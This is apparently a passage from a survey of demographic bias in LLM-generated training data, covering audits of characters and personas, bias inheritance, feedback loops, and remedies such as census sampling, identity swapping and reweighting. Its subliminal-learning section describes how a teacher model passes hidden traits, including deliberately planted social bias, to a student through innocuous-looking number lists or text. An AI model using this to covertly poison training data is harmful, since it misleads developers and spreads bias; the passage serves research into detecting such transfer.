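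A model can also describe the world fairly accurately when asked and still write something different. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, the same questions, then asked them for films, podcasts and other media featuring someone in each role.

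The five general-purpose models answered the questions much as local people did, with an average correlation of 0.81. The models' answers implied that 44% of the people in these roles were men, but 66% of the characters in the media they wrote were men. For cooks, the share was 16% in the answers and 79% in the media. The 44% and 16% figures are approximate because Kazemi and colleagues converted answers such as "most often men" into percentages.

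The shift towards men also varied with the language of the prompt. For India, Kenya and Nigeria, it was small in English but clear in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, though not in Hausa. A generator tested in English may therefore behave differently when writing training text in another language.

### Why the audits disagree

Women appear slightly too often in the stories that Shieh and colleagues collected and in the profiles of workers, but too rarely in most of the patient cases. The results conflict even more for White people, who are over-represented in the stories and under-represented among the workers. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had five models invent people to match answers to a personality questionnaire, and 99% of the people GPT-4o invented were White.

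Kazemi and colleagues attribute the conflicting results on women to differences in the roles, countries and languages that prompts specify, and to whether researchers infer gender from names or pronouns. The models differ as well. GPT-4's profiles had too few White workers, whereas GPT-4o's personality-based people were almost all White, but those two experiments also used very different prompts. No audit has separated the effects of all these factors. Developers therefore can't assume that a generator has a fixed bias they can measure once and correct for everywhere, so they need to count the people in each new dataset.

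### Frequency and portrayal

A group can appear often enough in generated text but only in certain roles. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on diversity in generated text, distinguishes erasing a group from confining it to fixed roles. It also cites evidence that generated text about minorities is more uniform.

Shieh and colleagues measured roles by adding a difference in power to their prompts, for example by asking for a story in which a star student helps a struggling one. They then calculated a subordination ratio, which is a group's share of the weaker roles divided by its share of the stronger ones. These are the counts for four names in the school stories:

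| Name | Stories without a power difference | Star student | Struggling student | Subordination ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |

Characters named Maria were rare except in stories about someone who was struggling. In one story by Claude 2.0, John is the best student in a Spanish class and tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico and has trouble reading and writing Spanish, her own language. Adding thousands of such stories to a dataset would raise the representation ratio of Latin American characters by portraying them as bad students.

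The largest subordination ratios are imprecise because they depend on very few stories. Juan's ratio would fall from 184 to 92 if he were the star student in 24 stories instead of 12. The direction is clear, though, since he was the struggling student more than 2,000 times.

Over-representing a group can express a stereotype. Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96% of its cooks Hispanic, although on average the workers it generated within an occupation were about as ethnically varied as real ones, in different proportions. In a dataset's overall totals, so many Hispanic housekeepers and cooks could hide a shortage of Hispanic people in other jobs.

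In the experiment with personality questionnaires, Amidei and colleagues changed the answers to give every person the maximum score for psychoticism, a trait that the questionnaire's designers associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking this trait to being non-binary or LGBTQ+. A developer who checked only the number of non-binary people might wrongly conclude that the group was well represented.

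Researchers can also choose the characters themselves and study how a model portrays them. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) put characters of different genders, races and religions into stories set in 87 places. They used a language model to list each character's traits and looked for traits that were more common in some groups. Stories from Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 associated women with anxiety, for example. Most stories were cheerful, and some associations became common only when the prompt asked for difficulties or conflict. In those stories, Asian characters often struggled to communicate, and Black characters faced racial tension.

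Pan and colleagues found hundreds of associations per group, but their test is lenient. A trait can qualify for a group if its overall distribution differs significantly between groups and it is more common in that group than in the one where it is rarest. The same trait can therefore count as distinctive of several groups. In stories about law and policy, for instance, "anxious" qualified for both White and Asian characters. The lists are useful for deciding what to examine, but a trait on them isn't necessarily a stereotype.

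### The right demographics with the wrong people

Personas can be unrepresentative even when their demographics are correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas with six open models. They took each person's age, sex, race and state from census data, then let a model write more and more of the rest:

| Persona | What the model adds |
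|---|---|
| Census only | Nothing |
| Objective details | Income, education and occupation, mostly from fixed lists |
| Subjective details | Political views, interests and similar details in its own words |
| Free description | A full portrait of the person |

A model then answered survey questions and voted in simulated presidential elections as each persona. The votes were closest to the real results when the personas used only census data, and moved further towards the Democrats as the model wrote more of the persona. In one simulation of the 2024 election, Llama 3.1 70B wrote free-form descriptions and cast the votes, and the Democrats won every state. The personas also became more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

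The models that answered the questions had their own biases, and one, Yi-34B, leaned to the right. But those biases can't explain why the same model's answers changed when the personas were more detailed. A likely reason is that the descriptions became more positive as they grew longer, with many words such as "proud" and "community" and few signs of hardship.

A developer who uses personas to vary training text could therefore match their demographics to the census exactly and still get mostly contented people with similar opinions. The problem persists in more recent models. According to *Necessary for What?* (2026), simulated survey respondents still give answers whose distribution is far from the real one, and they fail to reproduce most differences between groups.

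### Whose dialect?

Characters may also belong to a group without speaking the way many of its members do. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to use too few of the dialect's grammatical features. They also produced stereotyped content about African Americans in an extremely positive tone, so a check for hostile language would miss it.

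One probable cause is a shortage of training examples. Deas and colleagues examined 12 pretraining collections and found that African American Language was under-represented in all of them relative to the US population.

A generator can use so many features of a dialect that the text reads like mockery. A classifier that only detects those features could score a caricature highly, so developers need people who know the dialect to judge the text. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), annotators judge which of two continuations of a social media post better keeps the writer's way of talking, and separately whether either sounds exaggerated or stereotyped. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) asked Black Americans how authentic generated African American English was, and whether they wanted AI systems to write in the dialect at all.

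## How a trained model takes over the biases of its generated data

A skewed training set can bias the student's behaviour in several ways. It may have too few examples of a group for the student to learn much about them. It may link a group to a trait or a job more closely than they are linked in reality. Its labels may also reflect the generator's judgement, so if the generator decided which of two job candidates was better, the student learns to decide the same way.

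An exaggerated association can do more harm than you would expect from the percentages. Suppose a student model has to tell nurses from engineers by their biographies, and its training set has equal numbers of each. If women make up 90% of the nurses and 10% of the engineers, the word "she" multiplies the odds of "nurse" by 9. If a generator pushes those shares to 99% and 1%, "she" multiplies the odds by 99. When the rest of a woman's biography favours "engineer" by 20 to 1, a student that weighs the evidence correctly will label her an engineer after training on the first set (20 to 9) but a nurse after training on the generated one (99 to 20).

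### Bias inheritance in biographies and survey answers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned models on mixtures of human and generated text to see which biases the models took over from the generated text. They call this bias inheritance. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B. To test gender bias, they trained it on 3,600 biographies from six professions, with the human-written ones split evenly between men and women. To test cultural bias, they trained it on 2,833 survey questions about values and politics, with answers for Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures. Generated text made up 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of each mixture.

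Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts to elicit bias. Three kinds of prompt described one person by a single trait such as gender, by several traits together, or only by a name. Three other kinds described two colleagues in the same ways and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". For gender, a neutral prompt gave only the profession.

| Test | Effect of adding generated text |
|---|---|
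| Name the profession in a human-written biography | Accuracy rose for men and fell for women |
| Recommend a salary from a biography | Salaries rose for both, but more for men, with nearly every kind of prompt |
| Choose one of eight names for a job | Spanish names gained, men's more than women's, and Arabic names lost |
| Detect spam, hate speech and offensive or vulgar language | Scores generally rose at shares of 10% and 20% |
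| Detect social bias, homophobia, misogyny and insults | Scores fell even at small shares, and fell further at larger ones |
| Write a story about a named character | Negative adjectives became rarer for Spanish names, and more common for Arabic names at 20% and 50% |

The fourth row covers tasks that Li and colleagues consider only indirectly related to bias. They suggest that a little extra variety helped the student model generalise. The grouping is debatable, since hate speech targets groups of people, just as misogyny does.

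With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture, so a shortage of women in the training text can't explain why accuracy fell for women. The cause is more likely the content of the biographies. Li and colleagues blame the dominance of men in Llama's pretraining data, but they did not test this. The experiment also can't fully separate bias from the other faults of generated text, because raising γ increases both and they had no generated set that they considered unbiased.

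The survey questions show how labels can reflect a generator's judgement. One question is about how strongly people agree that making their parents proud has been a main goal in life. Llama answered these questions in roles such as "a person influenced by Spanish culture". Its answers differed from those of real respondents, more so for Arabic and Chinese cultures than for Portuguese and Spanish ones. A student trained on these answers learns Llama's estimates of people's opinions, including the inaccurate ones.

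The gender gap widened when Li and colleagues repeated the process, mixing human biographies with an equal amount of text generated from the neutral prompt in each round. Recommended salaries kept rising for men and falling for women, and accuracy at naming professions eventually fell for both.

But the direction of the bias depended on the model. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters shifted towards men, as Llama had, and the salary gap generally widened with model size. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shifted towards women. So did GPT-4o mini when Li and colleagues replaced half of a set of 89,600 human biographies with generated ones. They suspect that the developer's efforts to make GPT-4o mini fairer had biased it towards women, and that the generated text reinforced this bias.

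Because most of the bias in the study was introduced deliberately, the results are weak evidence of how much bias ordinary generated text passes on. The neutral prompt, which comes closest to ordinary use, produced the largest disparities in hiring. The models also trained mainly on their own text, and Li and colleagues left training on another model's output for future work. Their results therefore show a model's existing biases growing stronger, and may not hold for a small student that learns from a larger generator.

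### Three remedies and where they failed

Li and colleagues tried putting a warning before each generated text, such as "The following text may contain bias." They also tried masking, which replaced words such as "Arabic" with a placeholder, and "he" and "she" with "they". Their third remedy added a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\left\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\phi]\,\right\rVert^2$$

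Here $\phi$ is the vector that the student's last layer computes for a text. The term is zero when human and generated texts have the same average vector.

| Remedy | Where it helped most | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Naming professions, recommending salaries | Hiring, beyond a small gain at a 5% share; most cultural tasks |
| Masking | Small shares, biases stated in explicit words | Larger shares, and biases that remain once those words are gone |
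| Matching loss | Recommending salaries, hiring at smaller shares | Survey items that differed only in their answers; some kinds of biography at a 50% share |

Masking "she" in a nurse's biography doesn't change the rest of the description, which might still dwell on her kindness and leave out her training. GPT-4o mini had come to favour women, and masking raised the salaries it recommended for men and men's share of the jobs but didn't close the gap.

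The matching loss has a different weakness, since two very different sets of texts can have the same average. Suppose one number in the vector records how technical a biography is, and human biographies are split evenly between −1 and +1. If every generated biography scores 0, the averages match and the loss is zero, although the generated set contains neither kind. The loss also barely reflects the difference between a human item and a generated item that share a long question and differ only in the answer, because their vectors are almost the same.

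None of the remedies worked well on those survey items, because the problem was in the answer itself, which neither a warning nor a mask changes.

### Does training pass bias on or magnify it?

Bias can grow when the generator writes text that is more biased than the human text it learned from, and again when the student becomes more biased than the text it trained on. Li and colleagues compared students trained with and without generated text, so their comparison does not show at which point the bias increased. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the increase starts with the generator, which over-produces whatever is most common, so the student can end up with an exaggerated version of the generator's biases.

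How much a model amplifies a bias in its training data depends greatly on how it picks its output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) shows this with photographs of female healthcare workers. The photographs don't reveal whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse, and two-thirds of the existing ones are labeled "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely label will therefore label every new photograph "nurse". If 300 photographs labeled this way are added to 300 old ones, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that samples from its probabilities would leave the share at about 67%.

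Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on how far the bias can grow. Suppose each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the latest model, and that each model is at most $\delta$ more biased than its training data. In the long run, a share $k/(m+k)$ of the data carries the previous model's excess bias $a$, and the next model adds up to $\delta$. The excess therefore settles where

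$$a=\frac{k}{m+k}\,a+\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With equal numbers of human and model labels, the excess is at most $2\delta$. With nine model labels for every human one, it can reach $10\delta$. Taori and Hashimoto had language models continue toxic prompts over many rounds. Toxicity and repetition both increased, but much less with sampling than with beam search, which looks for the most likely text.

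Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of image models in which each model learned from the pictures or labels produced by the one before. When the chain started from photographs of celebrities, one gender group fell to 0% of the generated pictures. With a more balanced set of faces, the pictures deteriorated but the balance between groups held. Adding human data greatly slowed the decline, and choosing balanced training batches often made the classifiers fairer. Balancing did not help when the first generator rarely produced some groups, because there were few examples of those groups to choose from.

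Wyllie and colleagues also found that a developer could easily miss the problem. Each classifier seemed almost perfectly accurate and fair when they scored it against labels from its predecessor, because the two models made the same errors.

These were image models, but Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a similar test on a language model with half a billion parameters. It learned from human biographies, then trained for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. It wrote them either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a human biography or by following three human examples. In some runs each round trained the latest model further, and in others each round started again from an earlier model. The scores below are based on the difference between men and women in how often the model recognises their profession, so lower is fairer:

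| Round | Continued openings, same model | Continued openings, fresh start | Three examples, same model | Three examples, fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 18.9 |

In all four series, the gap widened in the first round, before the model had lost much general knowledge. The later rounds were less consistent than Proskurina and colleagues suggest. In one series the gap was almost back to its starting point by the fifth round, though by then the model was also worse at recognising professions. Generated text was not the only cause, because training on the human biographies had also raised the score, from 10.3 to 13.2.

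In the first series, the model's perplexity on its training text fell from 16.1 to 10.6 because each round's text was easier to predict. Over the same rounds, the gender gap grew and the model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 42% to 32%. A developer who tracked only the training loss would have missed both problems.

The main evidence that training on generated text doesn't automatically magnify a bias comes from Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* They studied a bias in reasoning, not a social one. Models that predict whether one sentence follows from another tend to predict that it does when the second reuses the words of the first. For example, they may wrongly predict that "The nurse thanked the doctor" implies "The doctor thanked the nurse". Zhang and Pavlick expected training on text from Llama-2-7B to strengthen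 this shortcut, raising accuracy on ordinary questions and lowering it on trick questions like this one. This pattern appeared clearly in only one of the six starting models they tried.

A possible reason is that the shortcut was more than twice as common in the generated text. In Zhang and Pavlick's counts of sentence pairs labelled "follows", the second sentence used only words from the first in 3.9% of generated examples and 1.6% of human ones. The shortcut was hardly more reliable in the generated text, however. If each label is equally common, a pair with complete overlap is labelled "follows" about 91% of the time in the generated text and 90% in the human text. When Zhang and Pavlick chose generated examples in which the shortcut always worked, accuracy on the trick questions fell towards zero.

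The student seems to respond to how strongly two things are associated in its training data. A generator therefore passes a bias on if it keeps the association about as strong as it is in human text, and magnifies the bias if it turns "usually" into "always", as with the nurses and engineers above. In most of Zhang and Pavlick's runs, human examples still helped more than generated ones on the trick questions, or at least did less harm.

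### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass to a student through text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe and extend, called this subliminal learning. It works like this:

1. A system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, tells the teacher that it loves owls.
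2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A program discards any answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
4. A student that starts as a copy of the same base model, without the owl prompt, trains on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often says "owl".

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input $x$, their outputs then differ by about $J_x\Delta$, where $J_x$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one training step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by $\eta J_x^{\top}J_x\Delta$. The part of that movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

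$$\Delta^{\top}J_x^{\top}J_x\Delta=\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The step can't point away from the teacher, whatever $x$ is about. A student that learns the teacher's numbers can therefore pick up some of its other habits. The argument applies less directly to the owl experiment, because a prompt doesn't change the teacher's parameters. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that such a prompt has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. The signal seems to be concentrated in the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that most of the effect disappears when training skips them.

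Later experiments gave conflicting results about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small correction to it. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

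Feng and colleagues showed that a student model can take on its teacher's preference without LoRA. When they trained a student on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that favored cats, it named cats 87% of the time after the most restricted form of LoRA and 3% after full fine-tuning. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small set many times was much less effective than adding new lists. A dataset that seems harmless in a small trial could therefore pass on a trait when a developer generates more of it.

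The condition that teacher and student share a base model has held up better, though not as a strict rule. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student improved at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests, but a student with a different base model did not. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, but it was usually weak. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, and measured how much more probable the teacher's favourite animal became:

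| Teacher and student | Students above every control student | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |

The last row is closest to training a small model on a larger one's text. Models of different sizes can't start from the same parameters, so subliminal learning should usually transfer bias only weakly in that case. This may not hold when students are trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Tang and colleagues found that sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage in that setting. The teacher assigns probabilities to the animal words even where the text never uses them.

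Most of these experiments involve simple preferences, but social bias may be passed on in the same way. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that harmless-looking text from a deliberately biased teacher increased social bias in students from three model families. In the bias-inheritance study, the generator and the student were usually the same model, the condition that most favours subliminal learning. Some bias might therefore have survived masking without a visible trace in the text, though Li and colleagues did not test for this. A developer who trains a model on its own output can't rule out such bias by reading the text and also needs to test the student.

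## Choosing and reaching a demographic balance

A developer has to decide who should appear in generated text before changing who does. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six models, 30 times each, to invent a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of real American chief executives and 49.8% of American residents, so all six models wrote too many women by either standard. But a model that made 40% of its chief executives women would have too many compared with real chief executives and too few compared with residents.

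### Four possible targets

| Target | Women among US chief executives | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | A student that must work equally well for every group | The result depends on how someone divides people into groups |
| Shares of the general population | 49.8% | Stories and everyday examples | Small groups get very few texts |
| Shares among the people concerned, such as workers in a job or patients with a disease | 33.0% | Simulating a real workforce or set of patients | The text repeats past exclusion |
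| Shares set for a purpose | The developer's choice | Extra practice on a group that the student handles badly | Every number needs its own justification |

Zheng and colleagues favour making the demographics of invented characters match the general population. When a model is prompted for a chief executive, it invents someone, so its answer can't misdescribe a real person. Workforce figures partly reflect discrimination and unequal access to training, and even accurate figures aren't automatically a standard for fiction. Zheng and colleagues would accept workforce shares if the stated aim were to simulate the workforce.

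Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, prefer equal shares, which make under-represented groups visible and counter stereotypes. They set a target of 25% of characters for each of four ethnic groups, one of which combined Asians and Pacific Islanders. Splitting that group in two would have made five groups with 20% each, raising the combined share of Asians and Pacific Islanders from 25% to 40%. Zheng and colleagues object to equal shares for this reason.

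Their objection is about fairness, but a developer of training data may also want equal shares for a practical reason. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a set of a thousand texts that matches population shares will include roughly ten about that group, which is probably too few for a student model to learn much from.

Population shares make little sense for a disease that mainly affects one sex. A model that estimates the probability of a diagnosis needs the shares found among patients, because it learns from them how common the disease is in each group. A model that must recognise the disease in anyone may do better with equal shares, which provide enough cases from the less affected group, but the true rates must then come from another source.

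Equal shares and population shares are nearly the same for sex, but can be far apart for race, religion and sexual orientation. Zheng and colleagues collected 51,840 texts covering six roles in 12 places, and measured how far the characters were from a target on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They then changed the target from population shares to equal shares and left the texts unchanged. The score for a given place, role and text format changed by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model. The models' overall scores fell by only 0.04 to 0.07, because many increases and decreases cancelled out.

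### Which official count?

Even a developer who settles on population shares has several official counts to choose from. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a million invented Koreans that NVIDIA released in April 2026. They divided the personas into 204 combinations of sex, age group and province, and calculated the total variation distance from official figures:

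$$\text{TVD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}|q(c)-p(c)|$$

Here $q(c)$ is the share of personas with combination $c$, and $p(c)$ is the official share. A distance of 0.01 means that for any group made up of these combinations, the share of personas differs from the official share by at most one percentage point.

| Official count | Distance |
|---|---|
| Registered residents, April 2026 | 0.0181 |
| Registered residents, January 2025 | 0.0075 |
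| 2024 census, everyone living in Korea | 0.0142 |
| 2024 census, Korean nationals only | 0.0056 |

The same personas look three times as accurate when compared with the last count as with the first. The register includes Koreans living abroad and leaves out foreign residents, so it covers different people from the census. The population also changed between January 2025 and April 2026, and the register's shares moved by 0.0160, more than twice the personas' distance from the January 2025 figures.

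These errors are all under two percentage points, while many audits of generated text found gaps of 20 or 30 points. The choice of count therefore matters mainly for a dataset that already matches closely.

### Drawing the people before the model writes

The most direct way to reach a target is to take the choice of people away from the generator:

1. The developer finds a census table that gives the share of each combination of attributes, such as sex, age group and occupation.
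2. A program draws one combination at random, with a probability equal to its share.
3. The program states these attributes in the prompt, and the generator writes the text.
4. A reader or a second model, without seeing the prompt, works out the person's attributes from the text. The program discards texts that don't match.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked in roughly this way, without the last step, in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*. They drew basic profiles from the Adult Income Dataset, which contains American census data, and had a DeepSeek model add life experiences and interests. They acknowledge that the data are dated and differ considerably from today's population. That mismatch was acceptable for testing a method, but it would defeat the purpose of a balanced training set.

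Generators usually follow stated attributes. For *MIRRORSTORIES*, Yunusov, Sidat and Emami (2024) gave three models a name, age, gender, ethnicity and interest for each story, and told them not to state these details outright. Human readers still identified the gender in 100% of cases and the ethnicity in 94%. The names may have helped, and the models may also have used stereotyped details, since they could only hint at ethnicity.

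The census table has to cover combinations, because separate tables for sex and occupation contain no information about how the two are linked. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found this kind of problem in the Korean personas. Their overall shares of women and men are almost exactly right. But their documentation says that sex, income, education and field of study each influence occupation independently, without interactions, and the shares within occupations are well off:

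| Occupation | Women among Korean workers | Women among the personas |
|---|---|---|
| Plant and machine operators | 9.7% | 29.3% |
| Craft workers | 11.1% | 24.9% |
| Managers | 18.8% | 39.5% |
| Clerical workers | 52.8% | 40.9% |

Bae had to sort 2,120 job titles into official classes. When the titles were sorted differently, the link between sex and occupation appeared closer to its real strength, though still weaker. Whether the weaker link counts as an error depends on the target. A developer who wanted equal shares of men and women in every occupation would welcome most of the weakening, but these personas are supposed to match Korean statistics.

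A developer can also change one attribute and keep the rest realistic. The program draws the group $g$ from the chosen target $p^*$, then draws the other attributes $x$ from the census figures for that group:

$$p(g,x)=p^*(g)\,p_{\text{census}}(x\mid g)$$

For plant operators, it would pick a woman half the time, then give her an age and education typical of women who do this work.

The number of demographic combinations grows quickly with finer categories. Replacing the six age groups in Song and Hong's table with single years of age increases the number of combinations from 204 to 2,754. Few official tables cover many attributes at once, so a developer who wants more attributes may have to sample whole anonymised census records.

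### Asking the generator to balance the people itself

Dimgba and colleagues left the choice of people to the model but fed it its own explanation of its bias:

1. The model wrote 24 short stories about people in one group of occupations.
2. The researchers counted the characters by gender and ethnicity.
3. They showed the model these counts and asked it to explain them. For managers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that its training data probably contained more stories about White or Asian people in such jobs.
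4. They asked for 24 new stories with equal and balanced proportions, and put the explanation into the prompt.

They compared this with the original prompt and with a simple request for balance. The figures show how many of the 25 groups of occupations had exactly 12 women and 12 men:

| Model | Original prompt | Request for balance | Request with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 16 | 21 |
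| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 11 | 8 |

The explanation helped Claude, but the other two models did worse with it than with the simple request. With GPT-4 Turbo, women outnumbered men in all 17 unbalanced groups. Ethnic balance improved more consistently, although GPT-4 Turbo's average distance from equal shares fell only from 23.5% with the original prompt to 20.3%.

It is hard to attribute even the improvements to the explanations, because the prompt that included them also asked for gender balance *within each ethnicity*, which the simple request didn't mention. A model's explanation of its bias also may not describe how it picked the characters.

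The method also has a practical drawback, because the model can only balance characters that it writes in the same response. When asked for one story, the models often wrote more than 800 words, but when asked for 24 at once, they wrote one to three sentences for each. A program that assigns 12 women and 12 men to separate prompts avoids this problem and gets the split right, provided the generator follows the prompts.

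### Swapping identities in finished texts

If the texts already exist, a developer can copy each one and change the person's identity in the copy. The simplest method is to swap words from a list of pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother". The student then trains on both the original and the copy.

Swapping the gender in each biography and keeping both versions removes the link between gender and everything else in the text. In the example of nurses and engineers, the word "she" would no longer make either job more likely, because every biography would appear with both a woman and a man. Swapping therefore gives every occupation equal numbers of women and men, which makes it unsuitable for a dataset meant to match a real workforce or group of patients.

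A word list is not enough to determine whether "her" should become "him" or "his", and swapping words this way can produce inconsistencies such as a man recovering from a hysterectomy. A language model can handle the grammar and may avoid these inconsistencies. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to change the patient's gender in generated notes. The change is made for testing, and other models then compare the discharge summaries written about the male and female versions.

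### Weighting the texts, or writing more

A developer can also leave the texts alone and make some of them count more in training. Each text gets a weight equal to its group's target share divided by its actual share. GPT-4's 1,000 heart failure cases had 901 men and 99 women, so for equal shares the weights are

$$w_{\text{men}}=\frac{0.5}{0.901}\approx 0.55,\qquad w_{\text{women}}=\frac{0.5}{0.099}\approx 5.05$$

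Men and women now each have half of the total weight. But an average that depends heavily on a few texts is less reliable. Survey researchers express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted texts that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{901\times 0.555^2+99\times 5.051^2}\approx 357$$

The 1,000 cases are now worth about 357. That figure understates the problem for women, because everything the student learns about them still comes from 99 cases. If one of those cases describes the wrong treatment or contains a stereotype, that flaw counts five times.

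Generating 802 more cases about women would give 901 of each and remove the need for weights. The new cases could include ages and symptoms that the first 99 lack, but the developer would have to vary the prompts to get them. The extra cases would also be cheap to generate, as Yu and colleagues' news articles were.

Weights work much better for small corrections. Song and Hong matched the April 2026 register exactly with weights between 0.87 and 1.24, which reduced the effective size of the million personas by only about 0.2%. This was possible because all 204 combinations had some personas, and weights cannot add a missing combination.

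If only separate totals for sex, age and region are available, a developer can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match the totals for sex, then age, then region, and repeats the cycle until all three match at once. Raking reduced the distance between the personas and the register from 0.0181 to 0.0073. Some distance remained because raking doesn't correct every combination of sex, age and region.

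### What balanced counts leave unchanged

A dataset can have the right number of people in each group and still combine their attributes implausibly. South Korea conscripts young men, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. Among the personas, only 1.1% of men aged 19 to 25 are on active duty, and the share peaks at 1.7% for those aged 31 to 35. The conscripts are almost entirely missing, even though each persona is possible on its own, since a 33-year-old can be a career soldier.

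Balanced counts don't prevent stereotypes either. A developer could reach its target number of Latin American characters with stories in which Maria is nearly always the struggling student. But the wording of the prompt can affect how a model portrays people. When Dimgba and colleagues added the explanations, the words Claude commonly used for Asian characters changed from ones like "patient" and "explained" to ones like "led" and "optimized". They did not test whether the explanations or the request for balance caused the change.

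The people in a balanced dataset may also sound alike. Song and Hong cite evidence that simulated respondents from one demographic group vary less than real ones, and weighting can't fix this. Bai and colleagues found that their personas were too positive even though they were based on census data, and had to add instructions to counteract this. A developer can check for uniformity by calculating each group's Vendi score, which is the effective number of different texts.

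One possible remedy is to use information about real people beyond their demographics. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from social media data and reports that they match demographic groups more closely than an earlier method's personas. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) selects personas whose answers to a personality test, taken together, resemble those of real people. This gave a closer match than raking, though the comparison favours the method because the personas were selected by the same kind of answers used to judge the match.

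### Does balanced text make the student fairer?

There is little direct evidence on demographic balance. An early example is ToxiGen, released by Hartvigsen and colleagues in 2022. Hate-speech detectors often flagged text merely for mentioning a minority, so the researchers had GPT-3 write about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. Detectors fine-tuned on these statements did better on human-written text. The important balance was between toxic and harmless statements about the same group, which is different from giving each group its proper share.

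In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swapped the gendered words in news commentary, then had Llama-3-8B rewrite the results with more context. For each of several small student models, they discarded the 30% of texts whose meaning the model was most uncertain about and fine-tuned it on the rest.

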